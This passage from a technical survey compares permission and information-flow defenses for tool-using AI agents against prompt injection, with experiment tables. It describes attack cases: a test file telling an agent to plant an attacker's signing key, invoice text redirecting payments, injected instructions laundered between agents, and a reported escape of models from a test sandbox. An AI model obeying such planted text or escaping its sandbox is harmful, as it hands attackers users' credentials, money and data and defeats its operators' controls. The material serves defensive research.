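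The argument holds only if the file names are harmless. Contributors can choose file names, so an attacker could try to use one to influence the initial prediction. Bouras and colleagues did not test this. Injected text can also affect which of the capabilities below the ceiling the orchestrator requests for other agents.

### A forged message in the test output

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to login code whose tests are failing. The ceiling lets the agents read the project, write in `src/`, and run `pytest` and a type checker. The orchestrator delegates the tests to a runner agent, which can read them and run `pytest`. A patcher agent will edit the code.

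A contributor has planted a test file that prints a message in the style of an automated build system. According to the message, the project's signing key has changed, and the agent should put a new key in `src/auth/keys.py` to make the tests pass. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge login tokens. The request doesn't look dangerous because `src/auth/keys.py` is an ordinary source file.

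| What the runner proposes | Fixed denylist | One policy for the whole task | Separate permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the tests | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Run `pytest`, which prints the message | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Write the attacker's key to `src/auth/keys.py` | Allows, because no rule names this file | Allows, because the repair needs write access to `src/` | Refuses, because the runner has no write capability |

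A policy for the whole task could stop this attack by permitting changes only to the buggy file. But the harness writes the policy before any agent has read the code, when it may be impossible to tell which file has the bug.

Separate permissions help here because the agent that reads the message is not the one that can edit the code. But if the attacker put the same message in a source comment, the patcher might read it, and a patcher with write access to all of `src/` could replace the key. The runner could also pass the message to the orchestrator, which might ask the patcher to make the change. If one agent did the whole job, its store would have to contain everything the job needs, so CapScope would protect no better than a single policy.

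### The 300-run experiment

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug, such as an off-by-one error in a date range. Four agents worked on each repair: an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests. All four used the model Qwen3.5-flash.

The planted text was in one of five places: the project's README, an instruction file called `AGENTS.md`, a file describing a reusable skill, a source comment or the test output. It contained a request for the agent to run a utility in the project or write to a project file. Either action could be normal maintenance, but the repair didn't require it. A successful attack left a distinctive mark on the disk, so the results count only completed attacks.

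The experiment compared four conditions. In the first, the agents had no limits. In the second, a fixed denylist blocked familiar dangers such as password files and the `sudo` command, which gives administrator rights. In the third, the harness generated one policy for the task before the agents read any planted text, and applied it to every agent. The fourth was CapScope. Each condition had 75 runs, three for each combination of project and location.

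| Condition | Runs in which the injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The denylist made almost no difference because the injected actions were ordinary project work that it did not list. The policy for the whole task stopped some attacks by removing permissions that no agent needed. CapScope went further by withholding permissions from agents that didn't need them, even when another agent did.

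The fall from 33 to 3 is far too large to be chance, but 75 runs are too few to estimate the remaining rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 11 percent. The model did not resist the attacks by itself, since an agent proposed the injected action in 34 of the CapScope runs. The harness blocked every attempt in 31 of those runs.

The difference of four repairs between CapScope and no limits could easily be due to chance. CapScope also completed as many repairs as the single policy, so the experiment shows no sign that dividing the permissions made repairs less likely to succeed.

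### Remaining attacks, failed repairs and added time

All three successful attacks on CapScope came through `AGENTS.md`, which the orchestrator normally reads. With the single policy, that file accounted for 11 of the 33 successful attacks. The orchestrator is a valuable target because it decides what the other agents do and requests their permissions. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can get through when a grant is broader than the subtask needs, such as a folder instead of one file. Planted text may also shape the subtask so that the orchestrator requests the permission the attacker wants or the harness adds it. In both cases the ceiling covers the action, so the later check correctly allows it.

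CapScope failed to complete seven repairs:

- In two runs, the initial prediction left out the permission to write the file that needed repair.
- In two, the runner proposed the right edit but couldn't make it, and the orchestrator did not pass it to the patcher.
- In three, the tests passed in the end, but the session reached its 15-minute limit and therefore counted as a failure.

Only the first two failures came from a ceiling that was too narrow.

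Runs with CapScope took more than twice as long on average as runs with no limits on tool calls. Five runs reached the time limit, but without them the mean would still be about 274 seconds. The delay includes extra calls to the model after refusals. In 27 of the 34 runs where an agent proposed the injected action, it did so more than once. Setting up the agents and their permissions may also have added time, but the experiment did not measure each cause separately.

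A developer at the keyboard could reject the first suspicious request and end the retries, or approve a legitimate request that the prediction had missed. The experiment didn't include these approvals, so it can't show how often CapScope would interrupt someone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring such systems by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

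The results also may not extend to larger jobs. Replacing a library throughout a big project, for example, would need permissions that are harder to predict from a request and a list of file names. Another model might respond differently to the planted text or to refusals.

### Permissions that a compiler checks

CapScope controls each call separately, so an agent that can read one file and write another can copy a secret between them. A programming language can give finer control by tracking which parts of a program can access the outside world. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the model writes short Scala 3 programs instead of making separate tool calls.

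TACIT's capabilities are values in the program, like those of *LACUNA*. Scala's capture checker adds to each function's type a list of the capabilities it uses. For example, a function that writes text to file f has the type

`String ->{f} Unit`,

where `{f}` shows that it uses f, and `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. The compiler checks these lists before the program runs. It also stops a program from keeping a capability after the block of code for which the capability was valid.

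TACIT uses the lists to protect secret text. When a program reads a secret file, it receives the contents in a sealed container. The program can transform the contents only with a function that uses no capabilities, and the result stays sealed. A program could count the characters in a signing key, but the compiler would reject a function that sent the key to `f`, because that function's type includes `{f}`. If the program prints the container, the contents are shown to the user but replaced with asterisks for the agent. A separate trusted model can summarize secret text without revealing it to the agent.

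Odersky and colleagues tested this with 120 combinations of ordinary tasks and injections, and 11 direct requests for secrets. Without the containers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed a secret in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Neither model revealed one with the containers, which mostly confirms that the containers work as designed. The completion rates for ordinary tasks are more informative, because sealed data could have made those tasks impossible. Sonnet still completed 99.2 percent of them with the containers, and MiniMax completed 90 percent.

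Writing Scala did not greatly reduce performance on programming work. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7 percent with TACIT and 43.3 percent with ordinary tools. In AgentDojo tests of two models, only one attack succeeded, when the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's recommendation. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks, while CaMeL, a system that tracks data while a program runs, completed 81.4 percent. Odersky and colleagues nevertheless describe TACIT's utility on AgentDojo as comparable to CaMeL's.

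*LACUNA*, from the same research group, lets a program call a model at the point where it needs a result. The model writes code for that point and can use only the variables available there, so those variables are its permissions. The compiler checks all the new code before any of it runs, so rejected code can't leave a job half finished. On AgentDojo, 7 of 949 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. An attacker can still misuse a capability the developer has made available.

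This approach depends more on the model's programming skill. In one set of customer-service tasks, the compiler rejected 89 percent of the code that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote. Across 392 such tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76 percent with *LACUNA* and 90 percent with ordinary tool calls, a large gap, though the abstract calls the two "on par".

Compilers could also enforce separate permissions for each agent. Odersky and colleagues suggest that one agent could give another a subset of its capabilities, and the compiler would reject code that used any others. They leave a full test to later work.

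*Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, 2024) proposes a related design called Bastion, which uses F*, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their code. A policy looks up the folders A that an agent may normally use, and another AI names a set R that the task doesn't require. The agent receives A \ R, the folders in A that are not in R. A bad choice of R can make the task impossible but can't give the agent a folder outside A. Omar and colleagues presented the idea at a workshop in September 2024 and reported no tests.

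In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues at Amazon (2026) describe a working system they built in Lean 4, another language that supports proofs. Every operation that touches files, the network or other programs requires a capability as an argument, so a tool's code can't express the operation without that capability. They proved that when one agent creates another, the new agent's permissions never exceed its creator's. The proofs cover individual checks, not the whole system, and don't show that malicious Lean code is harmless while it loads.

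### Code that a permitted command runs

A check on commands can't control what a permitted command does once it starts. In the signing-key example, `pytest` runs the code in the planted test file, which could replace the key without persuading any model. CapScope would check only the `pytest` command, which is permitted. CapScope's limits on reading also apply only to the `read` tool, so commands such as `grep` and `find` can search outside the permitted folder. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that CapScope still needs a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections available to a process whatever code it runs. If the runner's sandbox made `src/` read-only, the test file could not change the key.

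TACIT has the same gap, because Scala's compiler can't check an outside program that the agent starts. Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of permitted commands together with a sandbox. They say a sandbox alone is not enough, because an agent may have good reason to read a private file and to contact its model, and a sandbox that permits both won't stop it from sending the file's contents to the model.

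Eisenach and colleagues show how to divide the work of building a program between one agent that can edit and compile the code but not run the result, and another that can run the result but not change it. Compiling can itself run code, so that step needs its own sandbox, which has no network connection.

Removing the command line avoids part of this risk but makes agents less useful. Eisenach and colleagues measured this effect on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With Claude Opus 5, their system solved 41.7 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts when it had a command line, and 27 percent when it did not. They had not tuned their system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5 percent with all its permission checks turned off.

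A sandbox can also have flaws. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the software that fetched packages for them. Alhindi runs each agent and tool in a separate compartment on seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) of about 10,000 lines. Mathematical proofs show that seL4 keeps compartments apart in certain configurations. The kernel lets an agent call a tool only if the agent holds a capability for that tool.

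Alhindi's example is a team of agents that pays invoices. The agent that reads suppliers' emails can't use the bank. One agent can only approve payments and another can only make them, so neither can pay anyone alone. In a test on AgentDojo, these limits reduced the attack success rate from 48 to 7 percent. The kernel blocked 73 percent of attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code, a stronger attacker than the one CapScope assumes.

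The permissions on seL4 are fixed before the system starts, which suits a team with one regular job better than a coding agent that gets a different request each time. The kernel also checks only which function an agent calls, so if a false invoice deceives the approving agent, the kernel will still let that agent approve the payment.

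## Permissions attached to data: CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, attaches permissions to data, whereas CapScope and seL4 attach them to agents. Each value in a running task, such as an account number, carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and code checks that record before every tool call. CaMeL's lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on AgentDojo.

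### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL divides an agent's work:

- A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the untrusted text that the tools return.
- A quarantined model reads that text and extracts whatever the program asks for, such as an email address. It has no tools.
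- An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and labels every value.

Each label records where a value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers). For example, the readers of a calendar event might be the user and the invitees. The event's description might count as trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that receives the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". The policy for changing a password allows the call only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

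CaMeL's papers call these labels capabilities, but not in the sense of a token or a table entry. A label gives the policy the facts it needs to decide, but doesn't authorize anything by itself.

### The invoice under two attacks

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in `bill.txt`. The privileged model might write this program:

```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
details = query_ai_assistant(f"Find the account and amount in: {bill}", Payment)
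send_money(recipient=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The second line sends the bill to the quarantined model, which must return an account number and an amount.

In one attack, the bill contains an instruction to send another 500 dollars to the attacker. An ordinary agent might make that payment, because the model that reads the bill also chooses the next call. In CaMeL, the quarantined model can return only an account and an amount, even if the instruction influences its output. The privileged model wrote only one payment line into the program before anything opened the bill, so the interpreter never makes a second payment. Separating planning from reading stops this attack without any policy.

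In the other attack, the planted line says that the supplier has changed banks. The quarantined model returns the attacker's account number, and the program continues as planned. The number's label records that it came from an untrusted file, and a rule that Nikolaou and colleagues give for `send_money` forbids an untrusted recipient or amount. The interpreter refuses the payment if that rule is the policy, but with no policy the money goes to the attacker.

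Like AgentCap's check, this rule rejects a legitimate bill if the supplier's account number appears only in the file. If the user types the account number and the amount, the privileged model can write both into the program as fixed, trusted values. Typing only the account number satisfies AgentCap's check but not this rule, because the amount would still come from the bill.

### What labels add to limits on arguments

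Suppose a warrant lets an agent pay anyone on the user's list of saved payees. A line planted in a supplier's invoice could redirect the supplier's 98 dollars to the user's landlord, and a check on the argument would pass because the landlord is a saved payee. CaMeL can refuse this payment because the landlord's account number came from the invoice. It can still allow a payment to the same account with the same tool when the user asks to pay the landlord.

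Labels can also protect private information as an agent rewrites it, which is hard to do with limits on tools. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes could contain information from either, so only people who could read both may read the result:

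{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore can't send its reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on the first email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply. A rule based only on the recipient's address couldn't distinguish these cases, because Marco is a legitimate correspondent in both.

### Attacks that stay inside the plan

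Like AgentCap, CaMeL does not check the agent's final answer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a PDF with a hidden instruction for the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the agent's summary repeats the instruction, the user might follow it.

An attacker can also corrupt data wherever the policy accepts untrusted values. If the user asks for a summary of some emails, text in one of them could cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A policy that required trusted content would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sending anyone a summary of a stranger's email.

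The attacker has more influence if the program contains a conditional branch. Suppose the user says to pay a bill only if it is overdue. Planted text could make the quarantined model return "overdue" for a bill that isn't, and the interpreter would then follow the branch that pays it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the dual-LLM pattern to agents that operate a computer's interface, calls this branch steering and reports that some of these attacks work even with additional defenses.

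Information can also leak through a program's behavior. In Tallam and Miller's example, a loop fetches a web page n times, where n is a secret number. Each request looks harmless, but the website's owner can learn the number by counting them. Errors and running times can reveal secrets in similar ways.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a more direct leak in CaMeL's tracking. Their example works like this:

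1. Two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, start as true, and both are public.
2. If the secret account balance is above a threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false.
3. If `tmp` is still true, the program sets `rich` to false.
4. If `rich` is still true, the program sends an email.

The email goes out only when the balance is high, so it reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. When the balance is high, nothing changes `rich`, so its label stays public and the interpreter allows the email. An attacker who can only plant text can't write this program, so the privileged model would have to produce something like it on its own.

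CaMeL also runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries failed attempts. Garby and colleagues point out that whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. One attempt reveals at most one bit this way, but repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language whose interpreter they verified in Lean. They proved a form of noninterference. For untrusted data, this means that changing only the untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of the trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A programmer who needs an exception must write an `endorse` command, which a reviewer can find. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

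### Legitimate tasks that CaMeL blocks

CaMeL's privileged model must plan before it knows what the tools will return. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define which tasks this affects. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's files, emails and other data are d. The task is data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,

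where the intersection covers all possible d. In other words, a single sequence of actions works whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three latest emails is data independent. Doing whatever is due today on a to-do list is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

By their count, 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10 percent of its travel tasks depend on data in this way, compared with about 43 percent in Slack and 44 percent in banking. A CaMeL program can handle some of these tasks with branches, but only for possibilities that the privileged model covered when it wrote the program.

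Policies block further tasks. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved its utility on the banking tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, without attacks, and their results show a similar effect. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, its policies blocked 26, and in the other 22 the program did not do what the user wanted. The policies blocked eight of the 16 banking tasks. A utility figure for CaMeL therefore means little unless readers know which policies were in force.

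### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL discovers a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, and by then the agent may have sent messages or changed files. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program first. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program and each transition is a possible next step. It marks which tools the program calls and which arguments might be untrusted. A model checker, software that examines every path through such a machine, then tests the rules. The rule for payments is

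AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means that the value may have come from an untrusted source. The invoice program breaks this rule at its third line, so CaMeLoT rejects it before reading the bill. The model checker also returns the path that breaks the rule, which the privileged model can use to repair its program.

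Rules of this kind can also require something to happen later. For example,

AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

means that whenever the agent opens a ticket for a security incident, every path must eventually resolve the ticket or escalate it. A check on one call at a time can't enforce this, because no individual call breaks the rule.

Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are unavailable before the program runs. CaMeLoT treats a value as tainted if it can't determine the source, and it leaves the rules about readers to CaMeL. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. Excluding the 22 tasks that failed under both systems, the two gave the same result on 59 of the remaining 75 programs. CaMeLoT passed nine that CaMeL blocked, and blocked seven that CaMeL completed.

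Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven unsafe programs for a security team's agent, including one that disconnected a computer without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the result shows what the new rules can do but doesn't measure how often an agent would need them.

### Instructions that pass between agents

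CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator directs a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked it to summarize some job applications and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

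The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the entry as untrusted data, and it changed neither agent's program. The orchestrator then put the summary into a message that began "Send this summary to Julie". The notification agent treated the orchestrator as its user, so it handled the entire message as a trusted request. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to the agent's program.

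Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each inter-agent message into an instruction and a set of named variables. The receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Multi-CaMeL passes the summary as a variable with its label intact, and the program retrieves it at run time.

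They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that splits each setting's tools among several agents. They ran each model on 949 attacked cases under each condition.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
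| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In each agent, all the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL were cases of boundary laundering. But the agents had no policies, so these figures measure only how well separating planning from reading works. This configuration would not stop an attacker from changing the recipient of a planned payment.

Multi-CaMeL also inherits the interpreter's flaw in handling branches the program doesn't take. A value could depend on untrusted text yet keep a trusted label, and the interpreter would then allow that value into an instruction.

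On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because a tool's result required a step that the program did not include.

### Fides: a planner that can read some results

Fides, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. When a tool result contains untrusted data, Fides stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to a tool or ask a quarantined model about the contents. It can also open the variable, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any consequential call the model proposes afterward.

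Suppose the user asks the agent to check some emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the planning model is allowed to see that answer. The policy may accept this because an attacker can influence only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and guests into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" or supply a false date. The version of Fides that Costa and colleagues tested on AgentDojo did not restrict answers in this way.

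With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against Fides without policies. With policies on, AgentDojo's code counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after a manual review, leaving none. One of their reasons for exclusion was that an attack had only altered text, though altered text can still matter to its readers.

The table shows utility without attacks, in percent.

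| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | Fides with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

In three of the settings, Fides recovers much of the task completion lost to the policies, but it still completes far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. It does better with a stronger model, completing 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1. In banking, many failures were deliberate refusals, because the tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

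Fides tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what the agent's choice of tools reveals. An observer who sees that the agent created a calendar event can infer that an email asked for one. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean blocking most calls with public effects once the agent had read anything confidential.

Microsoft has since added Fides to its software for developers as an experimental feature. In an example from Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a public GitHub bug report contains instructions for an agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The agent may read the file, but Fides then marks the agent's context as private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the call or requires a person to approve it.

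That protection depends on correct labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its results as trusted and public, the opposite of a fail-safe default. According to Microsoft, GitHub's own tool server labels everything from a private repository as trusted. An injection planted by someone with access to that repository would therefore carry a trusted label.

### PACE: checking provenance and authority together

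CaMeL assumes that the privileged model reads only trusted text, but that text includes tool descriptions, which may come from strangers. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning model read untrusted text. It keeps a graph of how data have moved between sources, tools and files, and applies two tests to each proposed call just before it runs.

The path test looks for a route through the graph from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it calculates the set of links with the lowest total weight that would break the route if cut. It can cut only links that belong to the proposed call, since earlier calls have already happened. In practice, this often means blocking the call.

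The effect test compares what the call would do with what the user's request authorizes. Code turns the request into a capability with limits on resources, arguments, budget and time. Model output can't create or widen that capability.

The strict version of PACE allows a call only if it passes both the path test and the effect test. Li and colleagues proved guarantees for this version that hold if the graph and the tool descriptions are complete. They ran their experiments on a looser version, which can still allow a call that fails the path test if it passes the effect test. The proofs do not generally cover the looser version.

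The researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. For each benchmark, the table gives the success rate, in percent, of the most successful group of attacks, first without a defense and then with PACE.

| Benchmark | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 48.0 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 5.1 | 100.0 → 8.1 |
| AgentDyn | 32.5 → 0.0 | 19.5 → 0.1 | 19.5 → 0.0 |
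| ASB | 88.5 → 0.4 | 74.1 → 10.5 | 81.1 → 8.8 |
| WASP | 19.1 → 7.1 | 9.5 → 0.0 | 4.8 → 0.0 |
| InjecAgent (enhanced attacks) | 79.1 → 0.0 | 52.3 → 3.1 | 50.5 → 30.8 |
| MCPTox | 32.5 → 0.0 | 56.5 → 2.6 | 86.9 → 2.7 |
| PASB | 85.0 → 0.0 | 92.5 → 5.0 | 97.5 → 2.5 |
| MSB | 38.8 → 2.5 | 100.0 → 3.8 | 98.8 → 3.8 |

PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defenses, counting each group of attacks separately, and tied for the lowest in another 14. On the full benchmarks, its utility was at most three points below that of the undefended agent.

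The improvement over no defense is clearer than the ranking of the defenses. Up to 36 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL in these tests, while Peters-Gill and colleagues measured 0.5 percent or less in their version of the benchmark. On WASP, attacks succeeded more often against Fides than against the undefended agent, and Fides completed no tasks with Qwen. The rival systems may have been poorly matched to some of these benchmarks.

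Another experiment, with Qwen on 1,167 cases, tested PACE with different parts turned off. On the AgentDojo cases, either the path test or the effect test alone reduced attack success from 37.4 percent to zero. But utility fell from 76.8 percent to 13.6 percent with the path test alone, compared with 64.6 percent with the effect test alone and 67.2 percent with the complete system. The agents in these tasks constantly use what they read, so a rule against untrusted influence blocks most of their work unless there is another way to establish that the user authorized the call.

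## Who writes the policy: Progent, CapLite and fixed allowlists

Like every other check on arguments, PACE works only if something has already turned the user's request into limits on tools and arguments, and it enforces those limits even if they are wrong. In Progent, a language model drafts the limits for each task. In CapLite, ordinary code derives them from the tools' descriptions and the user's own words. In aiAuthZ, the system's operator writes a list in advance.

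A user could ask for the same payment in two ways. The first is "Send 98 dollars to account 4417 for the bill in `bill.txt`", where 4417 belongs to a supplier the user has never paid before. The second is "Pay the bill in `bill.txt`", which requires the agent to get the account number from the file. In both cases, an attacker has added a line to the file that gives account 9902 instead.

### Progent's rules

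A rule in Progent has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback that applies when Progent refuses a call. If the user typed the account number, the model might write this rule:

`allow send_money when recipient == "4417" and amount <= 98`

Conditions can compare numbers, look up values in a list or match regular expressions. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, and it refuses any call that no rule allows. By default, the fallback for a refused call is to return a message telling the model to try something else, but it can also stop the agent or ask the user. With this rule in place, Progent allows the payment to 4417 and refuses a payment to 9902.

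The task "Pay the bill in `bill.txt`" is harder because the model writes the first policy before the agent reads the file. The model can allow payments to anyone, or allow none and add a rule later.

Shi and colleagues designed Progent to make such additions, and they illustrate the process with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
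2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to allow the tools for reading email, looking up the Slack account and posting.
3. The lookup returns the account name `alice`, and the model proposes to restrict Slack messages to that name.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. If this fools the model, it proposes to allow `send_email`.

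Progent sorts these proposals by comparing sets of calls. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and otherwise it is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, looks for a call that P′ allows and P refuses. If there is none, Progent applies the new policy at once. If there is one, the new policy needs approval. The restriction in step 3 therefore takes effect automatically, while the additions in steps 2 and 4 have to wait. Between approvals the set of allowed calls can only shrink, the same property that Niyikiza's warrants have from parent to child.

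The solver checks whether an update expands the policy, not whether the policy is right. Suppose the model's first policy for "pay the bill" allows payments to any account. The model then reads the planted line and restricts payments to 9902. Because this narrows the policy, Progent applies it without asking anyone, then blocks payments to the real supplier. In the email example, the solver classes both Alice's genuine instructions and the attacker's as expansions, so whoever approves them has to tell them apart.

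### Progent's results in 2025 and later

Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, compared with 39.9 percent without a defense, and utility hardly changed. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies. To represent a careless user, the test accepted every policy expansion, so the solver blocked nothing. The improvement came from the rules GPT-4o wrote and the code that enforced them. When Shi and colleagues froze the first policy and allowed no updates, the attack success rate was 2.5 percent.

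The rate was zero when a person reviewed the policies, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who knows about security, never allows payments to arbitrary recipients and always rejects a malicious address. Zero is therefore what an ideal reviewer could achieve. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would have had few to read.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in both roles. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack that presented the harmful call as an authorized step, to get the model to write a rule allowing it, did no better, at 2.6 percent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that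 the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the result is weak evidence that Progent resists attackers who adapt.

The drawbacks were much greater than with GPT-4o. Utility under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls, because Progent queries the model again after tool calls. All of the lost utility was in the Slack and office settings, while utility in banking stayed at 31.9 percent.

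Larger sets of tools also make the rules harder to write. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it goes and follow some helpful third-party instructions, such as a request to log in before checkout. The agent has 33 tools on average, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo, and a task takes about seven steps. With Progent, the agent completed far fewer tasks there, which Li, Wen and colleagues say is because it is hard to choose the right permissions among so many tools. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They class "pay the bill" as predictable because the agent will obviously read a file and then send money, but a policy also needs the recipient, which nobody can predict from the request.

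### Fifteen models write their own policies

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested whether small models can write their own defenses. They ran four existing defenses on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. In each run, the same model acted as the agent and wrote what the defense enforced. For Progent, the model wrote the policy. For IPIGuard, it wrote a graph of planned tool calls, and for DRIFT, it wrote a planned sequence of calls and a list of limits on their arguments. For CaMeL, it wrote the program, but the policies on data came from CaMeL's developers.

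The attack figures below cover 929 cases per model, or 13,935 in all. They exclude 20 cases per model in which the attacker's only goal is to get the agent to include a particular sentence in its answer.

| System | Successful attacks | Models with at least one | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 2,322 | 15 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
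| Progent | 676 | 14 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 13 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 11 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 3 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

The model's mistakes let attacks through when it decided which calls to allow, as in Progent, but mostly made the task fail when it wrote a program for CaMeL. With one model, Granite-4.2-8B, CaMeL had no runnable program in 68 percent of cases.

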